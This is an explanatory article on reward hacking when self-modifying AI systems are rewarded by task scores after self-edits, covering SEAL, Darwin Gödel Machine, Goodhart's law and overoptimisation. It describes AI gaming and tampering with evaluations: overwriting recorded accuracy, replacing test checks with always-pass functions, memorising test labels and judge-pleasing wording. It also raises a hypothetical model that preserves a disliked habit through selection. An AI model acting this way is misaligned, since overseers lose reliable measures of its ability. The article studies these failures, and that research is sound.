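# Reward hacking when a self-modifying AI system is rewarded for its task performance after an edit

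## What does it mean to reward a system for its performance after a self-edit?

A self-modifying AI system proposes changes to itself, called self-edits. A self-edit can change the system's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), its training data, its prompts or its code. To decide which self-edits are worth having, designers commonly apply each edit, test the changed system on a set of tasks, and reward or keep the edit if the score goes up. They use the score as a proxy for how good the system is. Reward hacking occurs when an edit raises the score without making the system better.

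The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded actions more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in a sink, and negative rewards for breaking the mug. The learner's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the aim of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Large language models are first trained on huge amounts of text, and many are then trained with reinforcement learning, particularly for mathematics and coding.

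### The general scheme

Write θ for whatever an edit may change about the system, weights or code. The system proposes an edit e. An update rule U turns the old version into a new one, θ′ = U(θ, e). The designers run θ′ on tasks τ and compute a score S(θ′, τ), for instance the share of questions it answers correctly. The reward r is then either the new version's score or its gain over the old version:

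r = S(θ′, τ)  or  r = S(θ′, τ) − S(θ, τ)

Both formulas give outcome rewards, which depend only on how well the system performs after the edit, not on what e contains. A clear summary of a textbook chapter and a page of gibberish earn the same reward if they lead to the same score.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition of a self-edit, as an executable procedure that specifies how a system will modify itself to do better at a given task, so the edit could be almost any program. The paper also uses a normalised version of the gain, which divides the rise in accuracy by the largest rise possible (one minus the starting accuracy). A system that goes from 40% to 55% and one that goes from 80% to 85% both have a normalised gain of 0.25.

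The scheme has two nested loops. The inner loop applies one edit and tests the result. The outer loop uses the scores from many trials to determine which edits to reinforce or keep.

When the edits change the model's weights, the outer loop is usually reinforcement learning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material and earns a reward if training on it improves the model's answers. SEAL tries each edit on a copy of the model, so a bad edit does no lasting harm. Only a stronger tendency to write edits like those that scored well carries over to the next round.

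When the edits change code, selection serves the same purpose. The language model stays fixed, and the edits change its harness, the code that manages the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent (a language model equipped to read, write and run code) rewrite its own harness, tested each new version on programming problems, and favoured high scorers as the parents of further versions. Here the edited system itself persists, and later edits build on it. The chain of accepted edits from the first version to a later one is called a lineage.

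That system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. They acknowledge that this assumes a higher score on coding benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-edit. Most problems with outcome rewards start from assumptions like this, which are often true but would be unnecessary with a proof.

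Zweiger and colleagues compare the scheme to a student who prepares for an exam by rewriting her lecture notes. Suppose she studies from the new notes, takes a practice exam, and keeps that style of note-taking if her mark rises. The notes are e, the studying is U, and the practice exam, which is the only thing marked, is τ.

### How this differs from rewarding an answer

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model writes an answer and a checker marks it. The reward for a self-edit depends instead on what the edit does to the system that proposed it. The same edit can therefore earn a high reward at one time and none later, just as notes that help a beginner are useless to someone who knows the material. Because rewards earned by an earlier version of the model may not be accurate for the current one, Zweiger and colleagues recompute them with the current model instead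 of reusing old records.

A bad edit can also have lasting effects. If it passes the test, it becomes part of the system that attempts all later problems and proposes all later edits, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem affects only that problem. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) treat this inheritance as the difference between self-improving agents and agents that cheat on a single task, because failures can accumulate and compound across successive versions.

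Finally, a self-edit may change how the system is tested. Wang and colleagues give the example of a harness change in which most of the edits are harmless, but two lines overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. A student who rewrites her notes can't change her mark this way unless she also has access to the mark sheet.

How far this last point applies depends on what the designers include in θ. A model that can only write training text has no direct access to the code that scores it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can edit its own code but not the procedure that maintains the archive of versions and picks parents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that systems of this kind usually keep a fixed evaluation outside the loop, and that this still leaves them open to reward hacking. Its own design lets the search change the evaluators too, but checks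 each new evaluator against independent ground truth before it takes over.

### Systems that grade themselves

Outcome rewards are easily confused with an older idea, in which a model scores its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score each answer out of five. They then trained the model to prefer the best answer to each prompt over the worst, and repeated the process with the new version.

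Self-grading and outcome rewards both train a model on data it produced. In self-grading, the model judges its own answers and rewards them before any training on them. An outcome reward is given to an edit after the system has changed, based on its performance on tasks that usually have reference answers from an outside source. A model that grades itself can therefore reward its own errors of judgement indefinitely, while a model under an outcome reward at least has to get something right on a test it did not write.

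Zweiger and colleagues object that self-grading is limited by how well the model can already evaluate. Yuan and colleagues' results partly answer this, since their model became better at judging answers over the rounds as well as at writing them. In a standard comparison judged by GPT-4, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44% between the first and third versions. However, it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which is roughly what one would expect if the objection were right. Outcome rewards and self-grading can also overlap. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions for texts that come without them, and an outcome reward based on those questions would have some of the weaknesses of self-grading.

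### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the real aim. The score S is a proxy for ability. The measured gain is the rise in score on the tasks that determine the reward, and the true gain is the rise in the ability that the designers want. The reward depends only on the measured gain.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. J is a program's true score, which may be uncomputable because it can depend on everything the program would ever do. A gate, an automatic test that must finish and return accept or reject, therefore has to use a more limited score, such as performance within a fixed time limit. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. This existence proof uses programs built for the purpose. It shows that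 a steadily rising limited score does not guarantee any improvement in J, but it leaves open how often the two scores diverge in real systems.

The general observation is much older than self-editing AI. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for measures of the money supply that had tracked national income, and so inflation. By 1975, many of the relationships between money supply and income had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

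In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own later account, Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on some limited empirical observation. But he adds that, although the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened many economic relationships anyway, the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is stronger than the evidence supports for AI training, where optimising a score often improves the underlying ability, at least for a while. A safer reading is that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once someone optimises it. How soon and how far the two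 diverge depends on the measure and on how strongly it is optimised.

### Reward hacking and evaluation tampering

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the aim behind it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of their household robot, which may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables if it is rewarded for minimising visible clutter. This meets the stated objective but leaves the house no better organised. They distinguish reward hacking from cases in which a learner breaks constraints that its developers believed were secure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, likewise warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate. Exploiting a learned reward, passing only the visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which a program runs and neglecting qualities that nobody measures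 are all reward hacking, but a reader can infer little about the others from the rate of one.

For self-edits, the most important distinction is whether the reward hack leaves the test intact. Evaluation tampering is reward hacking that changes how results are produced, scored, recorded or selected. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, includes an example of each kind. A model asked to write a program that groups documents into clusters can store the expected labels for the known test inputs instead of clustering the documents. The test still runs as designed, and the program exploits a weakness in it. In a number puzzle where the model has access to the test file, it can replace the verification function with one that always reports a pass, which leaves no working test. Papers draw the boundary differently. *RH-Detect* classifies some test modifications as gaming,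 while Wang and colleagues use "harness tampering" for a wider class that includes breaches of authorisation and missing records, whether or not they raise the score.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A system's score can rise even if the system hasn't improved in the way the score suggests. The cause may be luck, a test that is too narrow, or manipulation of the test, and these call for different remedies.

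A system can score higher after an edit by luck, without any change in ability. Suppose it has an even chance of getting each of 20 questions right. It will score 14 or more about 6% of the time. If it proposes 50 edits that do nothing, and takes the test afresh after each one, there is about a 95% chance that at least one edit reaches 14. An outer loop that keeps the best scorer will then keep a useless edit. Rerunning the test usually exposes the edit, because the lucky score is unlikely to repeat. It would be a stretch to call this reward hacking, since the edit did nothing to raise its own score.

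A real gain on too narrow a test persists when the test is repeated. The system has become better at the tasks in τ, but the designers wanted something broader, and other abilities may not have improved or may have got worse. SEAL is a mild case. Its reward depends only on the passage the model has just studied, and when Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of edits, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. The program with the stored cluster labels is the extreme case, because its perfect score on inputs it has already met comes with no improvement on any others. Somewhere between these cases, an ordinary side effect gradually becomes reward hacking, and people can reasonably disagree about where. The natural remedy is a held-out test, made up of tasks whose contents and scores the system cannot see and which play no part in choosing edits.

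If an edit has replaced the scoring function, rerunning the test will give the same false result, and so will new questions scored the same way. Detecting this requires a measurement that the edit could not have affected, or an inspection of the edit itself.

None of the three requires intent. Luck involves none, and the other two need only that edits vary and that the outer loop favours whatever scores well, because the reward is the same whether an edit raised the score by design, by accident or as a by-product of a sensible repair. A model may also propose an edit in order to cheat, but establishing that takes evidence beyond the score. Wang and colleagues define tampering so that an auditor must be able to identify it from the observable difference between the system before and after the change, without reference to what the model intended.

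## How does the reward work when a language model writes its own training data?

SEAL makes it easy to follow an outcome reward from start to finish, because the model can change itself only by writing training text or choosing training settings. Zweiger and colleagues released a first version of the paper in June 2025 and presented SEAL at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, that year. They applied it to two problems. In one, a language model has to learn a passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it. In the other, the model chooses how to train itself on a few worked examples of a visual puzzle before attempting the next one.

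### From passage to score

The passages come from SQuAD, a standard set of short Wikipedia extracts with questions and reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues picked it because their model, Qwen2.5-7B, can interpret the passages when they are in its prompt but can't reliably answer the questions without them. A higher score after an edit is therefore fairly good evidence that the edit stored information from the passage in the model's weights.

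Each task is a pair (C, τ). The context C is the passage, and τ is the set of questions about it, roughly five per passage. A single trial goes as follows:

1. The model reads C with an instruction to list implications of the passage. The list is the self-edit, SE.
2. A program splits the list at its line breaks, adds the original passage, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the result. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, here simply to predict the given text. The updated copy is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
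3. The copy answers the questions in τ without seeing C.
4. Another model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with the reference answer and replies yes or no. The share of yeses is the copy's score.

To see why implications might help, suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work. A model trained on that sentence alone may learn little more than to repeat it. If the self-edit adds that work on the bridge began in about 1924, the copy is more likely to answer correctly when asked when construction started.

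The reward for the edit is binary:

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's score on τ, and 0 otherwise

For the SQuAD passages, Zweiger and colleagues use a stricter variant in which the model writes five edits for each passage and only the best one earns the reward.

### Why old scores go stale

The outer loop trains the model to write edits that earn this reward. It minimises

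L(θ) = −E[ r(SE, τ, θ) ],  with (C, τ) drawn from D and SE drawn from p(SE | C, θ)

where D is the collection of tasks and p(SE | C, θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ writes SE after reading C. Minimising L is the same as maximising the average reward. The weights θ come into the formula twice, because the same model writes the edit and then learns from it.

This is why scores from an earlier version of the model become outdated. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a training procedure can reuse old answers and their scores if it corrects for how much more or less likely the new model is to write those answers. That correction is not enough in SEAL, because the score for the same output may also have changed. The reward depends on the action and the state, and the state in SEAL is the pair (C, θ), where C is the context and θ is the model's weights. The model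 observes only C, because its weights are far too large to put in a prompt.

Changing θ could raise the average reward in two ways. The model could write better edits, or it could become a model that gains more from any given edit. Zweiger and colleagues leave out the second effect. The reward comes out of a whole fine-tuning run and a round of grading, so they can't differentiate it with respect to θ, and they treat it as fixed. For N passages and M edits per passage, this leaves the gradient

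∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ, θ)

Edits with a reward of 0 drop out of the sum, leaving the gradient for ordinary fine-tuning on the edits that earned a 1. So optimizing the objective means writing several edits, testing them all, and training the model to imitate the successful ones.

SEAL uses a version of this recipe called ReST-EM. It alternates between an expectation step, which samples edits from the current model and scores them, and a maximisation step, which fine-tunes the model on the edits that scored well. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO, two more common reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

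### What a score costs

Checking a mathematics answer can be as simple as comparing two strings, but scoring a self-edit requires a fine-tuning run and a test, which take about 30 to 45 seconds per edit. Because fine-tuning involves some randomness, Zweiger and colleagues repeat it with three random seeds per edit and average the scores. Each round uses 50 passages with 5 edits each, so it requires 750 fine-tuning runs (50 × 5 × 3), which take about six hours on two H100 data-centre chips. Two rounds require 1,500 runs and produce 100 selected edits for the model to imitate.

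Each edit takes a lot of computation to test, which limits how carefully the designers can measure it. With about five questions and three seeds, an edit's score depends on about 15 graded answers, so a few of the winning edits probably won by luck.

### How much SEAL improved

Zweiger and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 new passages with 974 questions in total. The model answered 32.7% correctly without any edit and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding self-edits raised the score to 39.7% when the model wrote them before any reinforcement learning, and to 47.0% when it wrote them after two rounds. Training text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The lead over GPT-4.1 is about seven questions, too few to rule out chance, but it is still notable that the smaller model did as well.

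The gain from reinforcement learning is smaller when the model has to absorb all 200 passages at once. In the June 2025 figures, trained self-edits scored 43.8% in this test and untrained ones 41.0%, a margin of 2.8 points, down from 7.3. Interference between passages may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the model trained on five self-edits per passage instead of one. Even the untrained model then had plenty of text to learn from, so any advantage the trained edits had in quantity would have mattered less.

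The puzzle experiment used ARC, a set of problems in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The self-edit here is a short form rather than prose. The model, the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, uses it to choose which transformations of the examples to train on (rotated or resized copies, for instance), the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to learn from all of the text or only the answers. It wrote 15 forms for each of 11 training puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues reinforced those that led to a correct grid.

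After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 forms (72.5%) led to a correct answer, up from 8 of 40 (20%) before it. The 40 trials aren't independent, because they consist of 5 forms for each of 8 new puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had also chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a single configuration designed by people solved all of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward can teach a model to pick workable settings, though the model may have learned only one decent configuration that it reuses everywhere. It is little evidence of how SEAL would do on ARC in general, where most puzzles are too hard for a model of this size.

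### Longer edits

The self-edits in the SQuAD experiment tended to get longer during training. Zweiger and colleagues give an example in which the list of implications becomes more detailed from one round to the next. A longer list covers more of the passage, so it might score better for that reason alone. To test this, they tried four new prompts, which requested a "long" list of implications, a "very long" list, a few different rewrites of the passage, and questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly under each prompt, before and after reinforcement learning.

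| Prompt | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite in different ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding one word, "long", to the prompt raised the score to 49.3%, compared with the 47.0% that the original prompt reached after 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

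Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model more than just to write longer text. Before training, the very long lists did worse than the long ones, so more text isn't always better. Training also improved the results for every prompt, and the best score, 55.6%, needed both a good prompt and two rounds of training. Zweiger and colleagues put the improvement at roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their own figures show only 2.5 points for the long list. We would expect this smaller gain if length explains much of the original improvement, but the rewriting prompt started from the same level and gained 6.2 points. Comparing trained and untrained edits of equal length would show how much of the gain is not due to length.

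I wouldn't call any of this reward hacking.

Longer notes that help the model answer more questions serve the aim of the reward, which is for the model to know the passage. But they make the rise in score harder to interpret, because the model may have learned how to teach itself or just to write more, and the reward can't show which.

### When the model also designs the format

In SEAL, people write the prompt that sets the form of the edit. Cheong and colleagues let the model write this too. Their model, Qwen3-8B, first produces a template made up of an instruction for turning any passage into training text and a set of training settings. It then applies the template to each passage, and the rest of the loop works much as in SEAL, with 750 self-edits per round. In one version of the experiment the model has no record of earlier attempts, and in the other it receives an archive of the two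 best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. Cheong and colleagues started the archive with four of SEAL's formats, including its two best (the rewriting prompt and the long list).

They compared both versions with two of SEAL's fixed prompts on 200 passages not used in training. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Most entries have a margin of error of about 3 points.

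| Template | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, implications | 20.3 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Human, rewriting | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| Model's own, no archive | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Model's own, with archive | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

The model's own templates peaked at 45.1%, below the best human template's 50.3%. But the human template scored 50.3% before any training, and by the second round the two were nearly equal. The 45.1% is also the best of five checkpoints, chosen after the fact, so it is probably somewhat too high.

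The initial 4.4% shows how much damage a self-edit can do. The model had chosen too high a learning rate, and fine-tuning wrecked the copy. The archive recorded two training templates with even higher learning rates as the worst so far, and the model then moved to safer settings. Without an archive, the model can learn from a failure only through its weights, and ReST-EM never trains on failures.

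The templates became much more alike in both versions. Cheong and colleagues measured how similar the five templates in each round were to one another, where 1 means identical. Without the archive, the similarity of the instructions rose from 0.79 to about 0.92, and the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. With the archive, it rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and the training settings became identical. The archive version settled on paraphrasing the passage in several formats and then listing implications, roughly a blend of the two human templates it had started with. None of the model's own templates displaced those two from the top of the archive.

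Much of this follows from the recipe. If one template does slightly better than the others on most passages, it supplies most of the winning examples, and the model learns to produce more like it. The next round then has fewer alternatives to test. The reward depends only on the score, so a new idea that might score well after some refinement gets no reward until then. Cheong and colleagues suggest that such systems need explicit pressure towards novelty.

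Their results for the rewriting prompt are perhaps more surprising. In SEAL, two rounds of training raised its score from 49.4% to 55.6%. Here, four rounds lowered it from 50.3% to 40.7%, even though each round trained the model on the edits that scored highest on the same measure. The score also fell on the 50 passages used for training, from 49.6% to 43.3%, so overfitting to those passages can't be the whole explanation.

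Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewrites got shorter as accuracy fell, while the lists of implications got longer and their accuracy held up. They suggest that longer rewrites have more chances to distort a fact, so selection may favour short, safe ones and, over several rounds, teach the model to leave things out. They didn't test this hypothesis separately, and their set-up differed from SEAL's in several ways. They left the original passage out of the training text, used a newer model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, kept the best two edits per passage instead of one, and had a different model grade the answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the reward always favours longer edits. The same reward can lengthen edits with one template and shorten them with another, and a method that works in one set-up may fail in a similar one.

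### Forgetting

SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so an edit that teaches the passage but erases other knowledge gets the same reward as one that erases nothing.

Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of edits and retested the model on all the earlier passages after each one. Accuracy declined but did not collapse. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The reward therefore didn't cause this loss, but it gave the model no incentive to avoid it.

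One remedy Zweiger and colleagues propose is to lower the reward when performance on earlier tasks drops. *STABLE*, a later project built on SEAL's code, instead checks each edit before merging it permanently into the model and limits how much damage it may do. It measures damage by, for example, the drop in exactly correct answers or the KL divergence, which indicates how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Both remedies protect only what the designers think to measure. For example, a penalty based on earlier SQuAD passages would not protect the model's arithmetic.

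### Which forms of gaming remain possible

SEAL's design rules out some of the most obvious ways to cheat. The model writes its edit after seeing C but not τ, so it can't copy the answers into its training text. It could in principle learn something about the questions for the 50 training passages, because edits that covered them were rewarded. That wouldn't help in the final test, which uses different passages, although some of these share topics with the training set. The model also can't alter the reference answers or the code that records the score. In the ARC experiment it has even less freedom, since it can only choose from a menu.

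The first of these protections works only if someone other than the model writes the questions. If the model wrote its own, it could choose questions it was sure to answer correctly after the edit.

Another possibility is that the model learned to fit the style of the questions. SQuAD questions are mostly about short facts stated in the passage, and the final test uses the same kind of question on new passages. A model that has learned to prepare for SQuAD questions would do well on both, whether or not it could use the information for anything else, such as comparing two passages or detecting that one of them is wrong. Researchers would have to test the edited model on other kinds of task to tell the difference.

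The grader is another weak point. SEAL instructs GPT-4.1 to accept answers with extra information as long as they fully convey the reference answer and don't contradict it. If the grader is lenient about contradictions, an edit could raise the score by making the model's answers longer and more inclusive. Cheong and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 with a shorter prompt that doesn't mention contradictions, and they didn't systematically check how closely the two graders agree. Using new passages doesn't prevent this problem, because a grader that wrongly accepts a certain style of answer will accept it on those passages too. ARC avoids the problem because a grid is either correct or not.

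The remaining gap is damage outside the passage. Of the three gaps, only this one has direct evidence, which comes from the forgetting experiment, but nothing in that experiment suggests that the model gained reward by forgetting.

Zweiger and colleagues' June 2025 paper reports no case of reward hacking, and Cheong and colleagues attribute the failures they analyse to bad training settings, loss of variety and drift from repeated training on the model's own text. Neither experiment was designed to detect hacking, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't occur. Two rounds of training on 50 passages also gave the model little opportunity to find an exploit. A longer run with a more capable model would be a much harder test of the design.

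## Why can the score rise more than the ability it is meant to measure?

Selecting edits by their scores sometimes improves the system, but by less than the score rises. Under other conditions, stronger selection makes the system worse while the score keeps rising. Which happens depends mainly on how the score's errors are distributed among the edits, and in simple models the answer is fairly precise.

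### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. In its terms, a "regulator" selects states of a system according to a metric. For self-edits, the regulator is the outer loop (or its designers), and the metric is the score.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. The highest-scoring edit among many is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from luck on the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no practical metric is exact.

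In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose a grader gives higher marks for more detail, and the model's more detailed answers are better at the lengths it normally writes. A series of edits could lengthen the answers until the extra detail is only padding, while the marks still go up. The rule "longer is better" was always slightly wrong, but the error was too small to notice in ordinary answers. The relationship can also change at a boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can withstand and the readings become too low.

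The causal variant occurs when someone changes a thing that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Among versions of a coding agent, those that write many tests for their own programs may be the better programmers, because careful agents tend to write tests. An edit that instructs the agent to write more tests need not make it more careful, but it will raise a score that counts tests. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that a prompt change in a production system raised the share of explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt led the model to use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. This is a single case from Wahi's own work, but the rise in approval is very large for a change of wording.

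In the extreme form of the causal variant, an agent sets the metric directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. A self-modifying system does the same if it edits its harness to overwrite the recorded accuracy.

The adversarial variant involves a second agent with goals of its own. Hypothetically, a model with the goal of keeping a habit its designers disliked could include the habit only in edits it predicted would score well, and the outer loop would then preserve it. A more ordinary form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Rewarding a model for its score creates the same type of incentive.

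Self-editing makes the causal and adversarial variants harder to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the changed grades as causal if the teacher is the regulator and as adversarial if she is an agent working under one. A self-modifying system is partly regulator and partly agent, since it proposes the edits and is also what is being tested. If one of its edits overwrites the score, the right label depends on whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own. Protecting the score file helps in either case, but a model with such an aim would look for another way to change the score, while a blind search would find one only by chance.

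### Picking the best of many noisy edits

We can work out the regressional variant exactly. Let T be an edit's true gain and E the error in measuring it, so the measured gain is M = T + E. Assume T and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σT and σE.

If we observe a measured gain of m, then a true gain of t requires an error of m − t. The relative likelihood of each t is therefore

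exp(−t² / 2σT²) × exp(−(m − t)² / 2σE²)

As a function of t this is another normal curve, and completing the square shows where its centre lies:

expected true gain = m × σT² / (σT² + σE²)

So we should believe only a fraction of the measured gain, equal to the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between edits. The same fraction applies to the highest-scoring of many edits, because the other edits' scores carry no information about that edit's true gain.

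Suppose σT is 3 percentage points and σE is 4. An error of 4 points is realistic, since the score of a system with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of 4 points on a test of 100 randomly chosen questions. The fraction is then 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the measured gains have a standard deviation of √25 = 5 points. On average, the largest of 5 draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.51 above. The table gives the results in percentage points.

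| Edits tried | Measured gain of the best | Its expected true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

When the outer loop tries more edits, such as 100 instead of 5, both the true gain and the score's overstatement of it grow. Under these assumptions, noise alone exaggerates progress but does not reverse it.

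*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the overstatement for loops of this kind and identifies it with the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. It also connects it to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage appears in their offspring. The offspring of the tallest plants will be taller than average, but by less than their parents were, because some of the parents' height came from good soil.

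*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction. In the example, the designers would multiply every measured gain by 0.36. This corrects the reported progress but doesn't help them choose a better edit, since using the same factor for every gain leaves the order of the edits unchanged.

Measuring each edit more accurately improves the choice. Suppose the designers can run 100 tests. If they test 25 edits four times each and average the results, the measurement error falls from 4 points to 2, and the top-scoring edit raises true ability by about 4.9 points on average, compared with 4.5 if they test 100 edits once each. The error falls this much only if the four errors for each edit are independent, which they won't be if every test uses the same questions.

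The assumption that the average edit does no harm is generous. Most random changes to a working program make it worse. If the average edit costs 4 points, the formula becomes

expected true gain = −4 + 0.36 × (m + 4)

An edit with a measured gain of 5 points then has an expected true gain of about −0.8, and the expected true gain is positive only when the measured gain is above about 7. An outer loop that accepts any positive score could therefore make the system worse while recording a gain from every accepted edit. *The Winner's Curse* paper works out a similar case, in which an edit lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise. Such an edit has about a 16% chance of a positive score, and when it gets one, the score is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 4 points, an edit that lowers performance by 4 points and gets a positive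 score would appear to raise it by about 2 on average.

Even here, a higher score still indicates a better edit. The bar for acceptance is too low, and raising it solves the problem.

### When more selection lowers the true value

Stronger selection does harm only when the edits with the highest scores are worse than those with merely good scores, so the grader's errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Wahi notes that a grader that adds the same amount to every score does no damage, because it ranks edits exactly as a perfect grader would. Independent normal noise isn't enough to cause harm either, as the table above shows.

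*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which we can treat as three kinds of edit. Good edits have a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and mediocre edits have a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. Each of these kinds makes up 49% of proposals. The remaining 2% are hacks, with a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0.64. Before any selection, the score looks like an excellent proxy because its correlation with true value is 0.88. Suppose an outer loop draws n edits at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

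| Edits drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, selection mostly picks good edits over mediocre ones. With 100, there is an 87% chance that the pool contains at least one hack, and selection always picks a hack if there is one. The outer loop can therefore find a hack simply by drawing often enough. Checking the correlation between score and ability on ordinary edits would give almost no warning of this.

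*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this pattern. It studies reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to supply the reward when training chatbots. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models to score highly on the proxies.

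They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, the gold reward R fitted these curves:

best-of-n:  R = d(α − βd)

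reinforcement learning:  R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

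Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Making the language model larger had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues also derived the formula for normal noise and used it to interpret their curves. If the proxy's only fault were independent normal noise, the gold reward could never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall, so something else must have contributed. They attribute α partly to the regressional variant and β mostly to the extremal one, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They expected their models to be too weak for the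 adversarial variant and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models capable of it.

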